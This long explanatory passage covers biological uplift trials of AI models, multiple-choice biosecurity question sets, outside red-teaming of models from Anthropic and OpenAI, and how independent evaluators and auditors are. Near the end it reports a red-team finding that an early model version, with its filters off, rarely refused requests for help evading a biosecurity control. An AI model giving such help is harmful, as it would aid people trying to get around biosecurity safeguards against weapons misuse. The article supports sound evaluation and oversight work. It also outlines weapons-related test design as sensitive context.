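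Anthropic also tested biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise, according to its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reported that the Mythos group's protocols were significantly better than those of the six people with only the internet.

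But the best protocol still contained two critical failures, so none would have worked as written, even though the average improved a good deal. The trial didn't measure whether users could find and fix the remaining errors, which determines how much the improvement matters. In a second trial, which had no internet-only group, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

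Anthropic has nonetheless been cautious about what its models can do. It already treats several of them as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people.

At least one developer has been less careful about what a small trial can establish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a new model, Beam, helped novices with planning more than another model, Kimi K3, did. It acknowledges that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two models can't establish that, because both might help novices more than the internet does.

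### Gains at the bench

Laboratory trials have been rarer, and the early ones were tiny. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people do basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic thought this suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts think, though simple procedures are a poor test of that. Gupta and colleagues also list a pilot with five people in each group. Its results tended to favour the group with AI, but the groups were too small for the results to be reliable.

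The research organisation Active Site ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

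Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected higher success rates, about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

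Other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet-only group (p = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

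The models did worst where participants needed exact details. In a DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. After eight weeks, participants with models found them less useful than they had in week two, while those without models had become more inclined to think one would have helped.

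The novices in the Scale AI study and those in Active Site's laboratory used many of the same models, but the gains were much larger and clearer in the Scale AI study, where the tasks were done on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is the most natural explanation, although the two studies also differed in participants, tasks and time limits. Active Site's trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it covered only some of the practical obstacles an attacker would face.

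The newest models in the trial were GPT-5, which participants could use from 7 August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their results to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do, since the models and people's skill in using them were changing quickly.

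## Gryphon's place among outside evaluators of AI models

A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes weeks, but a developer about to release a model needs tests it can repeat on each new version. Gryphon also supplied repeatable tests, and OpenAI was still using one of Gryphon's question sets in September 2026, more than two years after Deloitte bought the business.

### What Gryphon supplied

Casagrande told the senators that Gryphon provided red-teaming, repeatable tests, experiments and policy advice to clients that included leading and niche developers. Anthropic was the only client he named. OpenAI named Gryphon as a partner the following month, when it published the GPT-4 study.

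For Anthropic, Gryphon also held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, asking which kinds of misuse they thought dangerous and which gaps in knowledge currently prevented such misuse. The resulting scenarios went well beyond mass-casualty weapons and included wrecking an ecosystem, crippling industries that depend on biology, disrupting laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and reconstructing information removed from sensitive papers. Anthropic wanted the list so that it could train its models not to help with any of them. The list covers much that the uplift trials leave out, since they have concentrated on weapons and laboratory virology, though it can't show how likely each scenario is.

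Most of this work is still confidential. Outsiders can read an outline of the red-teaming, a few of the workshop scenarios, the results of the RAND and OpenAI studies, and models' overall scores on some of the question sets. The red-team questions and scores remain private. Casagrande described his statement as a high-level summary of what he could share, and Anthropic had called the details of its findings highly sensitive.

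### The 60 questions

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe its later use of Gryphon's material. For GPT-4o, in 2024, OpenAI again tested experts and novices on questions it had designed with Gryphon. OpenAI said it chose the firm for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. For o1, later that year, OpenAI added 50 open-ended questions based on problems from the careers of virologists and molecular biologists whom Gryphon had found.

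The set still in use in September 2026 has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that they cover five stages of creating a biological threat and focus on the points where a lack of practical knowledge would hold somebody up. To answer some questions, an outsider would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. For others, only someone who has tried the procedure should know the answer. OpenAI has never published the questions, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

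OpenAI sets the pass mark at 80%, the score experts get as a group when the most common expert answer to each question is used. The median score for an individual expert is 57%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, but it declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. Out of 60 questions, that is 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. To reach the pass mark, Astra would have to know the answers to ten of the 16 questions it refused. It would pass comfortably if it did as well on those as on the 44 it answered, 86% of which it got right. However, the refused questions may be harder than the rest, and there is no way to tell from the scores.

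OpenAI thinks the set may be saturated, meaning the best models now score too high to be told apart, and is considering retiring it. The best score OpenAI reported for the previous generation was GPT-5.6 Terra's 84.1%, also with refusals counted as correct. With only 60 questions, a score of about 85% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the gap between Terra and Astra could easily be noise. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, lists eight biology tests but does not name the Gryphon set.

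The set is one of four tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, a level it calls High. Astra passed three of the four, so OpenAI treated it as High and released it with safeguards. In 2023, Casagrande had hoped that question sets would help keep unsafe models from reaching the public. OpenAI applies this one less strictly, since it can still release a model that passes if it thinks the safeguards are good enough.

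Brent and McKelvey warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. The danger arises mainly when a model scores badly, because the developer might wrongly conclude that a novice would make no progress using it. A high score on the Gryphon set makes OpenAI more cautious, but neither a high nor a low score measures uplift, because the set is an exam.

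### Deloitte's work on Claude

The business also kept its connection with Anthropic after the sale. Anthropic chose Deloitte to grade its 2025 planning trial instead of grading it in-house. It got the participants from two contractors, Sepal AI and Mercor, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Deloitte was still contributing in April 2026, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview. An online summary of the card's outside partners, *SecureBio*, credits Deloitte, SecureBio and the firm Signature Science with developing long virology tasks in which a model has to design a complicated process from beginning to end. These tasks are harder than multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to recognise the right answer, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

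OpenAI's cards still credit Gryphon Scientific and not Deloitte, so it is unclear whether Deloitte's staff have revised the 60 questions since the sale.

### How independent the evaluators are

An outside evaluator can be independent in some respects and not in others, depending on who pays for the work, who controls access to the model, who decides what to publish, and who judges whether the risk is acceptable.

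Funding for the evaluations is the hardest thing to trace. Casagrande wrote that he was glad the leading AI companies had engaged his firm, but neither he nor Anthropic disclosed a fee. OpenAI ran the GPT-4 study itself and paid its expert participants $100 an hour, according to Walsh. RAND is a non-profit, and so is SecureBio, whose *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes its tests of OpenAI's flagship model. Non-profit status doesn't settle who paid for a particular test, however. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and doesn't depend on developers for its budget.

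The table compares the evaluators on the other three questions.

| | Access to the model | Publication | Judgement of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon's red-teaming for Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic supplied a special interface | Anthropic and Casagrande, in outline only | Anthropic |
| RAND's experiment with Gryphon, 2024 | Models with their safeguards in place | RAND | No release depended on it |
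| OpenAI's GPT-4 study with Gryphon, 2024 | OpenAI supplied a research version for experts | OpenAI, with Casagrande as a co-author | OpenAI |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI supplied several versions | SecureBio | OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI, for a limited time | OpenAI, in its system card | OpenAI |

Access includes time as well as software. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The UK institute, though publicly funded, had only a short time to test GPT-6 Astra. It was studying whether people could still monitor the model's reasoning, not biology. OpenAI reported that the institute could not complete some of its tests and that the short testing period limited the depth of its analysis.

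SecureBio had more control over publication than Gryphon seems to have had in 2023. On 2 December it published a finding unfavorable to OpenAI. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help evading a biosecurity control when OpenAI turned off the separate filters around the model. In response to SecureBio's report, OpenAI fixed the weakness before release, supplying an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been blocked anyway.

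None of these evaluators could stop a release. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes outside experts contributing at every stage, from the threat model to attacks on the finished safeguards. But a group of OpenAI's own leaders assesses the remaining risk and advises management on whether to go ahead with a release. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

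### Whether payment distorts the findings

A paid evaluator could gain by overstating risks, which creates demand for more testing, or by understating them, which pleases a client that may hire the firm again. Casagrande urged the senators to support larger experiments, and his firm was in the business of running them, so a sceptic could reasonably give his warning a little less weight.

On the other hand, Gryphon helped produce two null results that did not support its founder's case. This is some evidence that it wasn't simply promoting alarm. It is weaker evidence that Gryphon could resist a client, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to welcome the finding that GPT-4 gave little help. RAND had no model to sell, so its null result doesn't raise the same suspicion. But both organizations controlled their own publications. Casagrande's preview of the RAND experiment didn't match the published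 figures, which is a reason to prefer a published study to an evaluator's summary of it.

An evaluator's mission, like its funding, could bias its findings. SecureBio acknowledged reassuring evidence even though it exists to reduce the risk of catastrophic pandemics. One of its researchers, Kevin Esvelt, had helped Casagrande with the test tubes for the White House. On 2 February 2024, two days after OpenAI published its study, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), in *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*, told the US standards agency on SecureBio's behalf that current models did not seem to increase biological risk significantly. They cited the RAND and OpenAI studies, and added that the models were advancing rapidly.

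The practical argument for working with developers is that they control the models worth testing. Walsh thought a perceived conflict of interest would remain in any company-funded study meant to inform policy or public opinion. But he pointed out that funding a non-profit or a university would not by itself give researchers access to unreleased or modified models, such as the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave its experts. He also saw difficulties for government evaluators. In 2024, the lowest base salary for some of OpenAI's safety jobs was above the top of the general federal pay scale.

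Walsh's dilemma is real, but developers partly created it. They could give an evaluator access without paying it, or pay it and let it publish what it liked. Outsiders should want to know whether a paid evaluator could have published a bad result, and for most of Gryphon's work that information isn't public.

### Reviews and auditors in 2026

In July 2023, Anthropic called for new, impartial third parties to test models for dangers to national security, with proper safeguards for sensitive information. It released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 but had still not disclosed any such assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

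Anthropic had to decide whether a well-resourced team could use that model in place of the very rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that a team could not. The outside group that urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people thought this was probably right, but objected to how Anthropic had reached the decision. Anthropic had relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. It also appeared to have added no new automated test for this level of risk since May. It had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for some other dangers, but apparently not for this one.

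These reviewers could publish whatever they liked but had only public evidence. Gryphon's red-teamers in 2023 had been in roughly the opposite position. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because they could not check whether Anthropic had left out unfavourable results.

Anthropic has allowed a more thorough review of a different risk, that its models could automate research and development. It gave non-public material to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers wanted the same arrangement for biology, in which somebody outside the company would see all the data behind the decision, ask Anthropic questions and publish an independent conclusion.

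Outside auditing may soon become more common. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The pledge is part of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor.

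Each company will hire its own auditor, and Reuters did not report what the auditors may examine or publish. The internal controls the White House described are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Reuters mentioned no requirement to test for biological misuse, so a company could perhaps keep its promise even if its auditor never looks at biology.
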